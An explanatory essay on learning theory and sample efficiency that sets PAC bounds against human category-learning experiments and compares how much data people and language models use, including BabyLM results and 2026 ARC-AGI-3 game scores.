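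In the interview, Valiant thought large language models could probably do little beyond predicting the next piece of text. That judgement no longer holds, because the proofs that AI systems found in the autumn of 2026 required long chains of reasoning. Language models also follow instructions they have not seen before, which resembles the third ability.

If people avoid the theorems' limits by asking questions, reasoning or being taught, machines that do the same can avoid them too. If people are subject to those limits, the theorems are compatible with general intelligence. To defend the claim of impossibility, a critic would have to name something that people can use and machines cannot. Critics have proposed candidates, but no theorem of PAC learning identifies one.

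### Why a shared limit does not mean equal efficiency

Even if the reply succeeds, people and machines may differ enormously in how many examples they need to learn. A mushroom learner that considers only "and" rules needs far fewer examples than one that considers every rule, although both obey the same theorems. The existence of people shows that some learner has an inductive bias good enough for general intelligence, but not that any existing machine has one or that engineers know how to find one.

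A puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, which Aaronson discusses, illustrates how such differences arise. Goodman imagined a word, "grue", for things that are green until some future date and blue afterwards. A learner with "grue" among its basic concepts, and no word for green, needs a longer description to say that emeralds are green. If defining green took 1,000 extra bits, the finite-class formula would require about 14,000 more examples at ε = 0.05. Aaronson argued that a definition adds only a fixed number of bits, which matters less as problems grow. But a learner that cannot express an idea at all may be much worse off. Without differential equations, for example, it could represent Newton's mechanics only as an enormous table of results.

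Whether a real learner can succeed can depend on the exact amount of data and computation it needs. *Hierarchical Learning of Boolean Functions*, which follows up Valiant's work on concepts, argues that a theory of human learning needs detailed results for small, finite cases as well as proof that learning takes polynomial time. For example, with n features, a method that needs n³ examples and one that needs 10n both count as efficient in PAC theory, but with 1,000 features the first needs a billion examples and the second needs 10,000.

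People and machines also learn from different kinds of data. Valiant told Quanta Magazine that everyone knows what happens when you squeeze a paper cup full of hot coffee, but this is hard to find written down. People acquire such knowledge through evolution or as small children, by touching things. A machine that learns from text may have to infer it from indirect evidence, or get it from other sources such as video or a robot's sensors. Estimating how much this disadvantages machines requires measurements of what children, genomes and machines take in, which the theorems do not provide.

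## Experiments on how people learn new categories

The number of examples a person needs to learn a new category depends on their inductive bias. Psychologists study this bias by inventing categories and recording how participants learn them.

### Logically simple categories

In 1961 Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins compared six ways of dividing eight figures into two groups of four. Only six people took part, but Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues repeated the experiment with 120 students in *Comparing modes of rule-based classification learning* (1994), with 40 students working on each of the six divisions. The figures were squares or triangles, large or small, with solid or dotted lines. The students classified one figure at a time and learned after each answer whether it was right. They stopped after four rounds of all eight figures without a mistake, or after 400 trials.

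| Problem | Example of a rule | Average errors | Length of Feldman's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Go by shape | 4 | 1 |
| II | Solid squares and dotted triangles go together | 13 | 4 |
| III | Go by shape if large, by lines if small | 24 | 6 |
| IV | At least two of: square, solid, large | 26 | 6 |
| V | Go by shape, but swap one square and one triangle | 30 | 6 |
| VI | An odd number of: square, solid, large | 57 | 10 |

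The order was the same as in 1961, and the differences among problems III, IV and V were not statistically significant. There are 70 ways to divide eight figures into two groups of four. A learner that remembered everything and considered all 70 equally likely would average fewer than three errors on any of the problems. The students had imperfect memories and clearly found some of the 70 divisions more natural than others.

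Problem VI is a parity rule, so no single feature or pair of features helps to predict the category. Four of the 40 students had not mastered it after 400 trials. Problem II is a parity rule on two features, so no single feature helps either. The students still found it easier than problems III to V, where one feature gives the right answer for six of the eight figures, so they were not just learning which single features went with which category. Shepard and colleagues suggested that people learn to attend to the two features that matter and ignore the third.

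The last column of the table comes from *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (Feldman, 2000). Each entry is the number of times features appear in a short formula for the category that uses only "and", "or" and "not". Feldman noticed that these counts predict the order of difficulty, and tested the idea on 41 types of category with three or four features. Participants spent 10 to 20 seconds looking at a screen of invented amoebas sorted into members and non-members of a species, then classified the same amoebas one at a time. Each of six families of categories had between 20 and 57 participants.

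Accuracy fell as the formulas got longer and was higher when the species was the smaller of the two groups. Formula length and group size together accounted for about half of the variation. The effect of group size may explain an older finding that "and" rules are easier to learn than "or" rules. With two features, both formulas have length 2, but "and" picks out one of the four combinations and "or" picks out three.

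Feldman used approximate methods to shorten the formulas, and some can be shorter still. For problem III, "large and square, or small and solid" mentions only four features, and problem IV needs no more than five. Problem III then ties with problem II, although people found problem II easier, so formula length does not fully explain even the original order. Length also depends on which logical words are allowed. With a word for "one or the other but not both", the parity rule in problem VI would mention three features instead of ten. People find this problem very hard, which suggests that they don't normally build rules from such a word. People also find problem II harder than problems III to V when the features are hard to attend to separately, like the brightness and saturation of a colour, although the formulas don't change. *Pigeon category learning* (2019) likewise notes that the structure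 of problem II cannot by itself explain how well people do on it.

Both experiments tested people on figures they had already seen, so they measured how easily people take in a rule, not how well they apply it to new cases. *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2008) models a learner that generates logical rules from a grammar and updates their probabilities as it sees examples. The model's predictions agreed well with how people had generalised in several well-known experiments, both individually and on average.

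### Measuring flexibility with random labels

We cannot infer from a preference for simple rules how many rules people can consider. The VC dimension would measure this, but it is impractical to determine in people because showing that someone can label m items in every possible way means checking 2^m labellings. Zhu, Rogers and Gibson (2009), in *Human Rademacher Complexity*, instead measured how well people can learn labels that have no pattern. If a learner can find a rule for almost any random labelling, its success on training examples is weak evidence that it has found the right rule.

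To define Rademacher complexity, take n random items x₁, …, xₙ and give each a label σᵢ of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin. Each rule f in the hypothesis class H also answers +1 or −1. Then

R = E[ max over f in H of | (2/n) · Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) | ],

where E is the average over random items and labels. The sum is the number of matches minus the number of mismatches. If the best rule matches four labels out of five, for example, the sample contributes (2/5) × (4 − 1) = 1.2. The maximum is 2, for a class that can fit every random labelling.

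Eighty students, in eight groups of ten, each had three minutes to study a sheet of 5, 10, 20 or 40 items randomly labelled A or B. The items were either English words or computer-generated shapes that ranged from spiky to smooth. The students then did ten sums, which kept them from rehearsing the list, and labelled the same items on a fresh sheet. Nobody had told them that the labels were random or that the items would be the same.

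With five items, nine out of ten students found some spurious rule, such as whether a word contained the letter T. One student made up a story in which a queen sat in a meadow, someone threw a grenade, and conflict and skulls followed. The student took the label B on "queen", "meadow" and "grenade" to mean "before". With 40 items, about half of the students suspected that there was no rule.

R was 1.76 for five words. For 40 items, the published error bounds imply values of about 0.67 for words and just under 0.3 for shapes. Guessing would give 0.25, because chance alone produces some surplus of matches or mismatches. The students had therefore learned almost nothing about the random labels for 40 shapes. They could find many more spurious patterns in words because they already knew a lot about them.

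A theorem by Peter Bartlett and Shahar Mendelson turns R into a limit on errors. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H satisfies

error on new items ≤ error on training items + R/2 + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

With δ = 0.05, the limit for a student who labels all 40 training shapes correctly is 0 + 0.15 + 0.19, or 34 percent. To test the theorem, Zhu and colleagues gave 40 other students labels that did follow a rule, then tested them on 100 new items. The average results for each group of five students were as follows.

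| Rule | Errors on new items after 5 examples | After 40 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Spiky or smooth shapes | 11% | 5% |
| Middling or extreme shapes | 26% | 19% |
| Words with positive or negative emotion | 28% | 25% |
| Short or long words | 51% | 34% |

Every student's error stayed within the limit, but the test was easy to pass. The limit was above 100 percent for 22 of the 40 students and below 50 percent, the error rate expected from guessing, for only nine. The calculation also assumes that everyone has the same hypothesis class and answers with the best rule in it. If students did not try their hardest with the random labels, the measured R would be too low.

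The two word rules are more informative because they share the same items, and therefore the same R and the same limit. Yet after five examples, the students learning the emotion rule made errors on 28 percent of new words, while those learning the length rule did no better than guessing. All five students in the length group had labelled their training words correctly, but one had concluded that the category was things you can go inside. People tend to look for a rule about meaning before they think of counting letters, which suited only the emotion rule. Groups of five are too small for precise figures, but the gap illustrates that a measure of flexibility cannot predict how fast people will learn a particular rule.

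### Choosing one's own examples

In those experiments the students could not choose their examples. Castro, Kalish and colleagues (2008), in *Human Active Learning*, studied how much people gain by choosing them. They told 33 students that spiky alien eggs mostly hatch snakes and smooth ones mostly hatch birds. The egg shapes ran along a scale from 0 to 1, and the students had to find the point where the eggs changed from hatching mostly snakes to hatching mostly birds.

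If the eggs come at random and the rule has no exceptions, a learner knows only that the boundary lies between the smoothest snake egg and the spikiest bird egg it has seen, and its error after n eggs shrinks in proportion to 1/n. A learner that chooses its eggs can hatch the one in the middle of the scale, then the one in the middle of the half that must contain the boundary, and so on. Its error after n eggs is at most 1/2^(n+1), which is below 0.0005 after ten eggs.

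If a share η of the eggs hatch the wrong animal, halving no longer works, because one exception sends the learner into the wrong half for good. It can instead keep a probability for every possible boundary and always choose the egg that splits the total probability in two. For a variant of this method, the expected error is at most

2 · (1/2 + √(η(1 − η)))^(n/2).

This limit falls as e^(−λn), where the rate λ depends only on η. Fourteen students chose their own eggs in five sessions of 45 eggs, each session with a different value of η. Castro and colleagues fitted a decay rate to the students' errors in each session.

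| Share of exceptions (η) | Measured λ | Predicted λ | Eggs needed to halve the error, measured | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.031 | 0.347 | 22 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 0.042 | 0.166 | 17 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.037 | 0.112 | 19 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 0.030 | 0.053 | 23 | 13 |
| 0.4 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 139 | 139 |

When exceptions were absent or rare, these students located the boundary more accurately than the 13 who saw random eggs. Their errors fell roughly exponentially, as the theory predicts for learners that choose their own examples, but up to eleven times more slowly than predicted. Eyesight explains part of the gap, because people could barely distinguish shapes less than 0.06 apart. A learner that halved the remaining range perfectly with each egg would reach about that width after four eggs, so most of the 45 eggs could add little.

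The agreement in the last row is weaker evidence than it seems, because at a rate of 0.005 the error falls by only about a fifth over the whole session, and at that noise level students who chose their eggs did no better than those who saw random ones. Students who saw random eggs also learned more slowly than the theory allows. At two of the five noise levels, their errors did not decline statistically significantly.

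Six more students saw eggs chosen by an algorithm. Their guesses were much better when there were many exceptions, but nearly all had noticed that the algorithm was closing in on the boundary and gave its latest egg as their guess.

### Generalising from a few positive examples

People learned more slowly than an ideal learner in the egg experiment, where the theory described the problem completely. They seem to learn much faster when they hear a new word applied to a few things and have to work out what else it covers. In *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning*, Tenenbaum studied a simple version of this task. Six participants saw dots on a screen that stood for healthy combinations of insulin and cholesterol. Tenenbaum told them that the dots were random examples from inside a rectangle and asked them to draw it. Over 216 trials, the number of dots varied from 2 to 50 and their spread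 from a quarter of a unit to 8 units, on a screen 24 units wide.

Suppose that three dots fit inside a 2-by-2 square, and that the true rectangle is either this square or a 4-by-4 one around it. The larger square has four times the area, so if it were the true one, each random dot would have a 1/4 chance of landing in the smaller square, and all three would have a 1/64 chance. The three dots are therefore 64 times as likely to land there if the smaller square is the true one, and ten dots would be about a million times as likely. Each rectangle h that contains all n dots gets a weight proportional to 1/|h|ⁿ, where |h| is its area. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle. Horning's grammar learner used similar reasoning when it treated the absence of a phrase as evidence that the language did not allow it.

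The tightest rectangle around the dots has the highest weight, but it is usually too small. Three random dots span on average half the width and half the height of the true rectangle, so the tightest one covers only about a quarter of its area. Tenenbaum's model therefore combines the predictions of all the rectangles that contain the dots, according to their weights. If the learner has no expectation about size, a point at a distance d to one side of dots that span a range r in that direction belongs to the concept with probability

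(1 + d/r)^(−(n−1)).

When the dots span 4 units, this probability falls to one half at 1.7 units beyond them with three dots, 0.3 units with ten, and 0.06 units with 50.

The participants followed this pattern. They drew their rectangles further beyond the dots when the dots were few or widely spread, and the spread mattered less as the number of dots grew. Contrary to the formula, their margins did not grow in proportion to the spread when there were few dots. Tenenbaum attributes this to the limited size of the screen. A version of the model that builds in a typical rectangle size, with one adjustable number, fitted the participants' averages very well.

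The PAC learner that Blumer and colleagues analysed always draws the tightest rectangle around the dots, however few there are. Its guarantee holds for every distribution, whereas the size principle depends on the examples being spread evenly through the concept. If a teacher took every example from one corner, a learner relying on this principle would become more and more confident in a rectangle that was far too small. The PAC learner would draw the same small rectangle, but its guarantee would still hold, because it covers only accuracy on further cases from the same corner.

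Tenenbaum's participants could make sensible guesses from two or three dots because they knew that the concept was a rectangle and assumed that the dots were typical of it. A third model, in which the dots were chosen without regard to the concept, left the same margin around them however many there were, and did not match what people did. The participants' task was also much easier than meeting the PAC standard, since nobody can reliably find the edges of a rectangle to within 5 percent from three dots.

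### Learning a character from one example

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, reduced the number of examples to one. They collected 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 writing systems. Participants saw one drawing of an unfamiliar character and had to pick another drawing of it from among 20 characters of the same alphabet. The 40 participants were wrong 4.5 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for random guessing.

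| Learner | Errors |
|---|---|
| Lake and colleagues' program-based model | 3.3% |
| People | 4.5% |
| Neural network designed for comparing pairs of images | 8.0% |
| Standard image-recognition network | 13.5% |
| Direct comparison of the two shapes | 38.8% |

The program-based model represents a character as a short program for drawing it with a pen. It builds these programs from a library of small pen movements, searches for the ones that could best have produced the example, and checks how well slightly changed versions of them could produce each of the 20 candidates. The model learned this library from 30 other alphabets, using recordings of the pen strokes as well as images. With only five alphabets to learn from, its error rate rose to just over 4 percent, and the standard network's rose to between 22 and 24 percent.

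Picking one of 20 characters takes a little over four bits of information, which one drawing can easily supply to a learner with prior information about how handwriting varies. The model learned most of this information from thousands of drawings of other characters, and its designers built in the assumption that characters consist of strokes. When Lake and colleagues removed its information about how drawings of the same character vary, its error rate rose to 11 percent. When they allowed it only one stroke per character, its error rate rose to 14 percent, about the same as the standard network's. The participants were adults with years of practice in reading and writing, so the experiment measured how well people learn a new character when they already know many others.

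Lake and colleagues wrote in 2015 that people were still far better than machines at learning new concepts. People had lost that lead on the recognition task by 2017, when Pranav Shyam and colleagues published a neural network that worked from the images alone and had an error rate of 1.5 percent. Lake and colleagues also tested how well their model could draw new versions of a character. Judges who tried to tell its drawings from people's were right only 52 percent of the time.

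### People and language models on the same concepts

Language models can also learn a concept from a few examples in their input, without further training. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) tested several of them on a task from a 2016 experiment on people. The learner sees sets of objects, has to label those that fit an unknown logical rule, and finds out the right answers as it goes. The models received text descriptions of the objects instead of pictures. Their answers resembled people's at least as closely as those of Bayesian models designed for the purpose.

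*Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) used a language model to generate many category-learning problems intended to resemble everyday ones, then trained a second model to solve such problems in general. It compared the second model with the students who had worked on Shepard's six problems, and concluded that an inductive bias towards the kinds of problem found in everyday life explains how people learn.

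In *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models* (2026), Lepori, Johnston and colleagues looked for such a bias inside five small language models. When they gave each model four words from one category, such as four sports, the probability of other words in that category rose more than that of unrelated words. They found this for about 100 categories, from birds to prime numbers.

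They then tried to predict how the four words changed a model's internal state. They averaged the numbers the model uses to represent each word, then applied one fixed transformation that strengthens some features and weakens others. For new lists of words, this predicted the change with over 80 percent of the best accuracy possible for a method that ignores word order. A method that could adjust the transformation to each list did no better. The models had apparently learned in advance which features usually matter when things have something in common. For instance, being a bird matters more than having a vowel as the second letter. The students who failed to notice word length seem to have had a similar preference.

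Lepori and colleagues did not test people, and they used categories that had appeared many times in the models' training data. The models in the other two studies were also trained on a great deal of human writing, which may have included descriptions of these experiments. Similar answers from people and models therefore do not show that the two learn in the same way.

In all these experiments, people learned quickly only when they already had suitable expectations, about rectangles, pen strokes or the meanings of words. Without them, people did no better than learning theory would predict on random labels, and considerably worse on the alien eggs. A language model that needs only four words to recognise a category also relies on expectations it already had. Neither the people's fast learning nor the model's contradicts the theorems, whose lower bounds are for the worst case. In both cases,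 the number of examples in the experiment is a poor measure of how much data the learner needed altogether, since most of it came earlier.

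## How much data people and machines use

An adult in a laboratory experiment has already learned from a lifetime of experience and, on some accounts, from evolution. A language model gets most of its earlier data in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict a large body of text. The ratio between the two totals can be several hundred thousand to one or about one to one, depending on what we count.

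### Words and tokens

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses the estimate that someone who hears or reads 2,000 words an hour, 16 hours a day, will have encountered about 200 million words by the age of 18. Children need only part of that to learn to speak. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites studies in which children process sentences much as adults do by the age of five, after about 50 million words.

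Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, a token is about three quarters of a word. Few leading companies publish how many tokens their models were trained on, but Patel puts the number at tens to hundreds of trillions.

| Learner | Amount of language | Multiple of an 18-year-old's |
|---|---|---|
| Child of five | 50 million words | 0.25 |
| Person of 18 | 200 million words | 1 |
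| Chinchilla (DeepMind, 2022) | 1.4 trillion tokens | About 5,000 |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba, 2025) | 36 trillion tokens | About 135,000 |
| A model trained on 100 trillion tokens | 100 trillion tokens | About 375,000 |

The ratio is this large partly because the model learns far more facts than a person does, from text that covers dozens of languages and more subjects than anyone could study. The comparison would be fairer if both learners ended up knowing the same things.

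### Counting the other senses

People also see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that, counting all of this, a person takes in roughly the equivalent of tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. By that estimate, Qwen3's training text is only a few hundred to a few thousand times as much.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun has compared raw bytes instead. If the two million fibres of the optic nerves each carry about one byte a second, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has received about 115 trillion bytes through the eyes. At four bytes a token, the model's 36 trillion tokens come to 144 trillion bytes, which is roughly the same amount.

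Neither unit is clearly right. What the eyes see changes little from one moment to the next, so a byte of vision usually contains much less new information than a byte of text. Patel also objects that people born blind or deaf are as intelligent as everyone else, which suggests that the billions of sensory tokens are not what makes people smart. This shows that people can do without either sense, but not that sensory experience as a whole contributes little, because a blind child still hears, touches and moves.

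### Language models on a child's budget

A more direct comparison is to train a machine on about as much language as a child hears, which the BabyLM challenge has invited researchers to do since 2023. Entrants may use at most 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard, or at most 10 million in a smaller track. The standard collection includes speech to children, children's stories, film subtitles and simplified Wikipedia articles. Since 2025 the organisers have also limited training to the equivalent of ten passes through the text.

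One of the main tests is BLiMP, which consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 0.5. Bazin and colleagues compare the best results.

| Learner | Training text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100 million words | 0.75 |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million words | 0.81 |
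| GPT-BERT | 100 million words | 0.86 |
| People, individually | | About 0.9 |
| People, combined answers | | 0.96 |

GPT-BERT is trained both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words. Trained on 10 million words, it did better than GPT-2 trained on 100 million, so its different method and training text together more than made up for having a tenth of the data.

These models do much worse on the rarer constructions that linguists use to argue for innate grammar. On a test of such constructions, GPT-2 scored 0.65 after training on 10 million words, and on forming questions it was hardly better than chance even after 50 million. Bazin and colleagues conclude that small models have neither refuted nor confirmed the argument for innate grammar. Comparing models with children is also difficult because a model that reads its text ten times has an advantage over a child, who hears each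 sentence once. And models trained on speech addressed to children score about the same as models trained on an equal amount of Wikipedia, which suggests that they don't use the speech as children do.

In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report that some entrants matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the grammar test BLiMP, although Llama models train on trillions of tokens. Basic grammar evidently does not require that much text, but knowledge of the world seems to require more than grammar does. In the 2026 round, the model described in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) scored 59.5 percent on a test of basic facts about objects, people and space, where guessing gives 50 percent. That was the highest score on that test recorded in the 100-million-word track at the time.

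Progress has been uneven from year to year. In 2025, no entrant in the 100-million-word track beat the previous winner, GPT-BERT, on the combined language tasks. The 2026 round added a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese together. *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) describes the model that was leading this new track at the time of submission, 11 points above the paper's baseline. Edman and Fraser used a large language model to summarise and translate the training text, so their small model benefited indirectly from the enormous amount of text the large one was trained on.

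### Learning from a child's camera

Children also see many of the things that people talk about. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that a boy named Sam had worn on his head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered about 1 percent of Sam's waking life in that period. According to PsyPost's *AI autonomously learns language through the experience of a single child*, it provided 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. The utterances contained about a quarter of a million words, counting repetitions.

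The network converts each frame and each utterance into a list of numbers. Training makes the lists for a frame and an utterance more similar if the two occurred together, and less similar if they did not. If Sam's parents often say "ball" when a ball is in view, the word and the sight of a ball end up with similar lists.

Vong and colleagues then showed the network a word and four pictures taken from Sam's recordings. It picked the right picture 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, scored 67 percent. On pictures of objects from other sources, Vong's network scored only 35 percent. The experiment showed that a network without built-in knowledge of language can learn the names of some visible things from very little data. It did not test verbs or grammar, and the network learned from transcripts, so it did not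 have to pick out words from a stream of sound.

Later work has filled some of these gaps. *The First 1000 Days* uses recordings made in children's homes every day over years. A learning program that started with no knowledge of language received each child's input in order. It found units of speech corresponding to English sounds and learned thousands of words in about the time each child took. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) describes a vision model trained only on 868 hours of video from several children's head cameras, equivalent to about three months of waking life. Without any labelled examples, it did about as well as leading supervised models on many visual tasks.

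Standard methods for connecting vision and language do less well. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and Villar Corrales (2026) trained models on datasets that varied in how closely the words matched the images. They found that current methods depend on a close match, as in captioned web images, and learn little from recordings like those from a camera worn by an infant, in which people often talk about things that are out of view.

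### Evolution as earlier training

A newborn's brain is already the product of evolution, while a network usually starts with random numbers. Some writers therefore treat evolution as the human equivalent of pretraining. The size of the genome limits how much evolution could have passed on.

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, which takes two bits to record, so the genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. (Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes is the size of a file that uses a whole byte for each letter.) A brain has about 100 trillion connections. Recording even one bit for each would take 12.5 terabytes, nearly 17,000 times the capacity of the genome, so genes cannot contain the detailed wiring of an adult brain. They also don't contain the vocabulary of English, since a child of any ancestry learns whatever language it hears. They can contain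 instructions for growing a brain, such as which types of cell connect to each other, what feels rewarding and how connections change with experience.

The finite-class formula gives an idea of what such instructions could be worth. Suppose that each possible genome gives its owner a hypothesis class of at most N rules. A learner without a genome could consider the classes of all possible genomes together, which contain at most

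2^(6,000,000,000) · N

rules. The natural logarithm of the first factor is about 4.2 billion. At ε = 0.05, the learner therefore needs at most 83 billion more examples than someone who was born with the right genome. Qwen3's training text has over 400 times as many tokens.

This calculation considers only information. Tokens in running text are not independent labelled examples, and no computer could search through all those classes. An actual network may need far more data because its training method does not search for the kind of prior that evolution produced. The mushroom learner's restriction to "and" rules can be stated in one sentence, but a learner without it had to see nearly every kind of mushroom. A short prior can therefore save a lot of data for a learner that would otherwise have no suitable bias, but much less for one that already searches through short priors.

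Patel doubts that evolution should count as pretraining. In his view, evolution determined the settings of the learning process and the goals that drive it, and the equivalent of training happens during a person's life. But engineers also choose a network's settings, based on decades of experiments, so a network does not start from nothing either. Networks also learn from text that records what people took centuries to find out. A complete count would have to include this recorded knowledge for both people and networks, because children learn it at school.

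Experiments with video games suggest that prior knowledge accounts for much of people's speed at learning. Rachit Dubey and colleagues showed in 2018 that people took much longer to finish a simple platform game when unfamiliar patterns replaced its ladders, keys and monsters, although the rules were the same. Disguising the objects hardly affected a program that learned by trial and error, because it had no prior knowledge of them.

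### The sample-efficiency argument

Sample efficiency means learning well from few examples. Critics in 2025 and 2026 stated the argument from sample efficiency roughly as follows.

1. General intelligence requires the ability to learn new skills from little new data.
2. Machines need thousands of times as much data as people to learn the same skill.
3. For many skills that much data will never exist. Therapists rarely record their sessions, for instance, and in many jobs the situation changes before enough examples have accumulated.
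4. Larger models will not close the gap.
5. Therefore current machine learning will not produce general intelligence.

Unlike the argument from too much data, this one has empirical premises, so measurements can support or refute them.

In support of premise 2, critics have used the video game StarCraft II to estimate that machines need more than 2,500 times as much practice as people. DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached the game's highest league in 2019 after, by their count, 60,000 years of play against versions of itself. A person who turned professional at 35, having played 16 hours a day since birth, would have played for about 23 years, and 60,000 divided by 23 is about 2,600. The critics deliberately overestimated the human figure, which makes the ratio too low, but their figure for AlphaStar probably makes it too high. DeepMind described 12 agents that trained side by side for 44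 days, each with 16,000 games running at once. At normal speed this comes to about 1,900 years per agent and 23,000 years altogether, so 60,000 years looks like a total for the whole group, with games running faster than normal. The ratio is also weak evidence about systems that have already learned something before they meet a new game, because AlphaStar started with no prior knowledge and first learned by imitating nearly a million human games.

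*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* gives a similar example of a vision model that needs 1,000 photographs of bananas to recognise them 91 percent of the time. CLIP can recognise bananas when given only the word, but only because its training images included them. Patel points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving cars have needed at least a thousand times as much data, even if the teenager's whole childhood counts as training data. Patel also notes that companies hire hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for a single office skill, and that models may attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times.

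For premise 4, Patel relies on a formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to DeepMind's language models in 2022. A model with N parameters and D tokens of training text has a prediction error of about

E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28,

where E, A and B are constants. If a developer divides computing power between size and data in the best way, the term with N is about 0.82 times the term with D. An infinitely large model would have no N term, so the D term could grow by 82 percent without increasing the total. That corresponds to about 8.5 times less data, which is small beside a gap of 135,000.

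However, the formula describes one way of training, and another may have different constants. GPT-BERT's advantage over GPT-2 shows that changing the method can matter. But that advantage was measured in small models on a grammar test, so it doesn't show by itself how far the gap could close.

### Paying once and learning from context

The first reply to the argument is that a company pays for pretraining only once and can then copy the model as often as it likes, whereas a person's education serves only that person. If a billion people use a model trained on 36 trillion tokens, its training comes to 36,000 tokens per user, less than a short novel. Patel accepts this and expects it to make many common office tasks worth automating. The reply addresses the complaint about waste but not premise 3, because copying a model does not produce data that nobody has.

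A better answer to that premise is learning from context, in which a model learns a new task from examples or instructions in its input. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a word list and about 400 example sentences for Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. Judges rated its translations from English into Kalamang nearly as highly as those of a person who had studied the same materials. Its translations from Kalamang into English were clearly worse than the person's.

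Learning from context needs few new examples, but models can do it only after a lot of training. Catherine Olsson and colleagues traced part of this ability to small circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. Charpentier and colleagues cite Olsson's finding that these circuits develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, over ten times what a person hears and reads by the age of 18. Charpentier's team found that models trained on a BabyLM budget do not learn reliably from context.

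Machines therefore compare much better with people when we count only the new data each uses than when we count all the data each has ever used. However, a model loses what it learns from context when the session ends, unless the system stores notes or somebody trains the model further. Patel points out that even trained models need large amounts of expert data to become good at a new profession, whereas an experienced programmer doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language.

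People also choose much of what they learn from. A comment on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* notes that people can look for information they lack and get feedback on their own attempts, while pretraining text stays the same whatever the model has already learned. Some of the human advantage may therefore come from asking better questions, which also helps learners in the theorems on membership queries.

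### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn something new from little experience. Chollet (2026) introduced it in March as a set of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out by trial what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The games use no language and require only basic concepts, such as objects and space. Scores depend on whether the player finishes the levels and how many actions it needs.

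About 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, tried the games. At least some people could solve each game, but not everyone could solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* shows that 9 of 13 participants finished every level of one game, but only 2 of 12 finished every level of another. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so it leaves out those who got stuck.

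In March the leading models scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3. In July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached 8 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard set-up and 99.9 percent in a second set-up. In the second set-up, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average.

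The two set-ups differ in the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The other harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's reasoning between moves. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises OpenAI for basing its claim to have reached AGI on the higher score. The criticism is fair for comparisons between companies, but the second harness seems at least as suitable for comparing the model with people, because human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Six months earlier, no model would have scored even 62.7 percent.

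Other developers had caught up by late November, when ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 98 percent. The list does not name the harness, but its score for GPT-6 matches the run with OpenAI's memory features. Several smaller models released that autumn still scored below 6 percent.

If premise 2 refers to new data, these results are strong evidence against it for this kind of task. The leading models now need less experience of an unfamiliar game than a typical successful person does. Companies may have trained their models on similar games, but many of the human participants had probably played video games too. The models have still had far more data in total than any player.

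ARC Prize does not regard the scores as proof of AGI, because the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals. They are also much simpler than commercial video games. NYU's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, which predates the September results, proposes a harder standard, which is to learn any new game from scratch in the tens of hours a skilled person might need. In robotics, machines still need far more new data than people do. According to Patel, a person can learn to operate a robot arm remotely within hours, while robots trained on millions of hours of demonstrations still cannot carry out complex, open-ended tasks.

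## How trained networks compare with the theory's bounds

Learning theorists worked out how many examples a neural network should need long before networks could recognise photographs. Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, studied networks of linear threshold units. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. For a network with W weights and N units, they proved that the VC dimension is at most 2W log₂(eN), so it grows only slightly faster than the number of weights. They then showed that

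m ≥ (32W/ε) · ln(32N/ε)

examples are enough. If the network gets at least a share 1 − ε/2 of these right, it will almost certainly get at least a share 1 − ε of new cases right.

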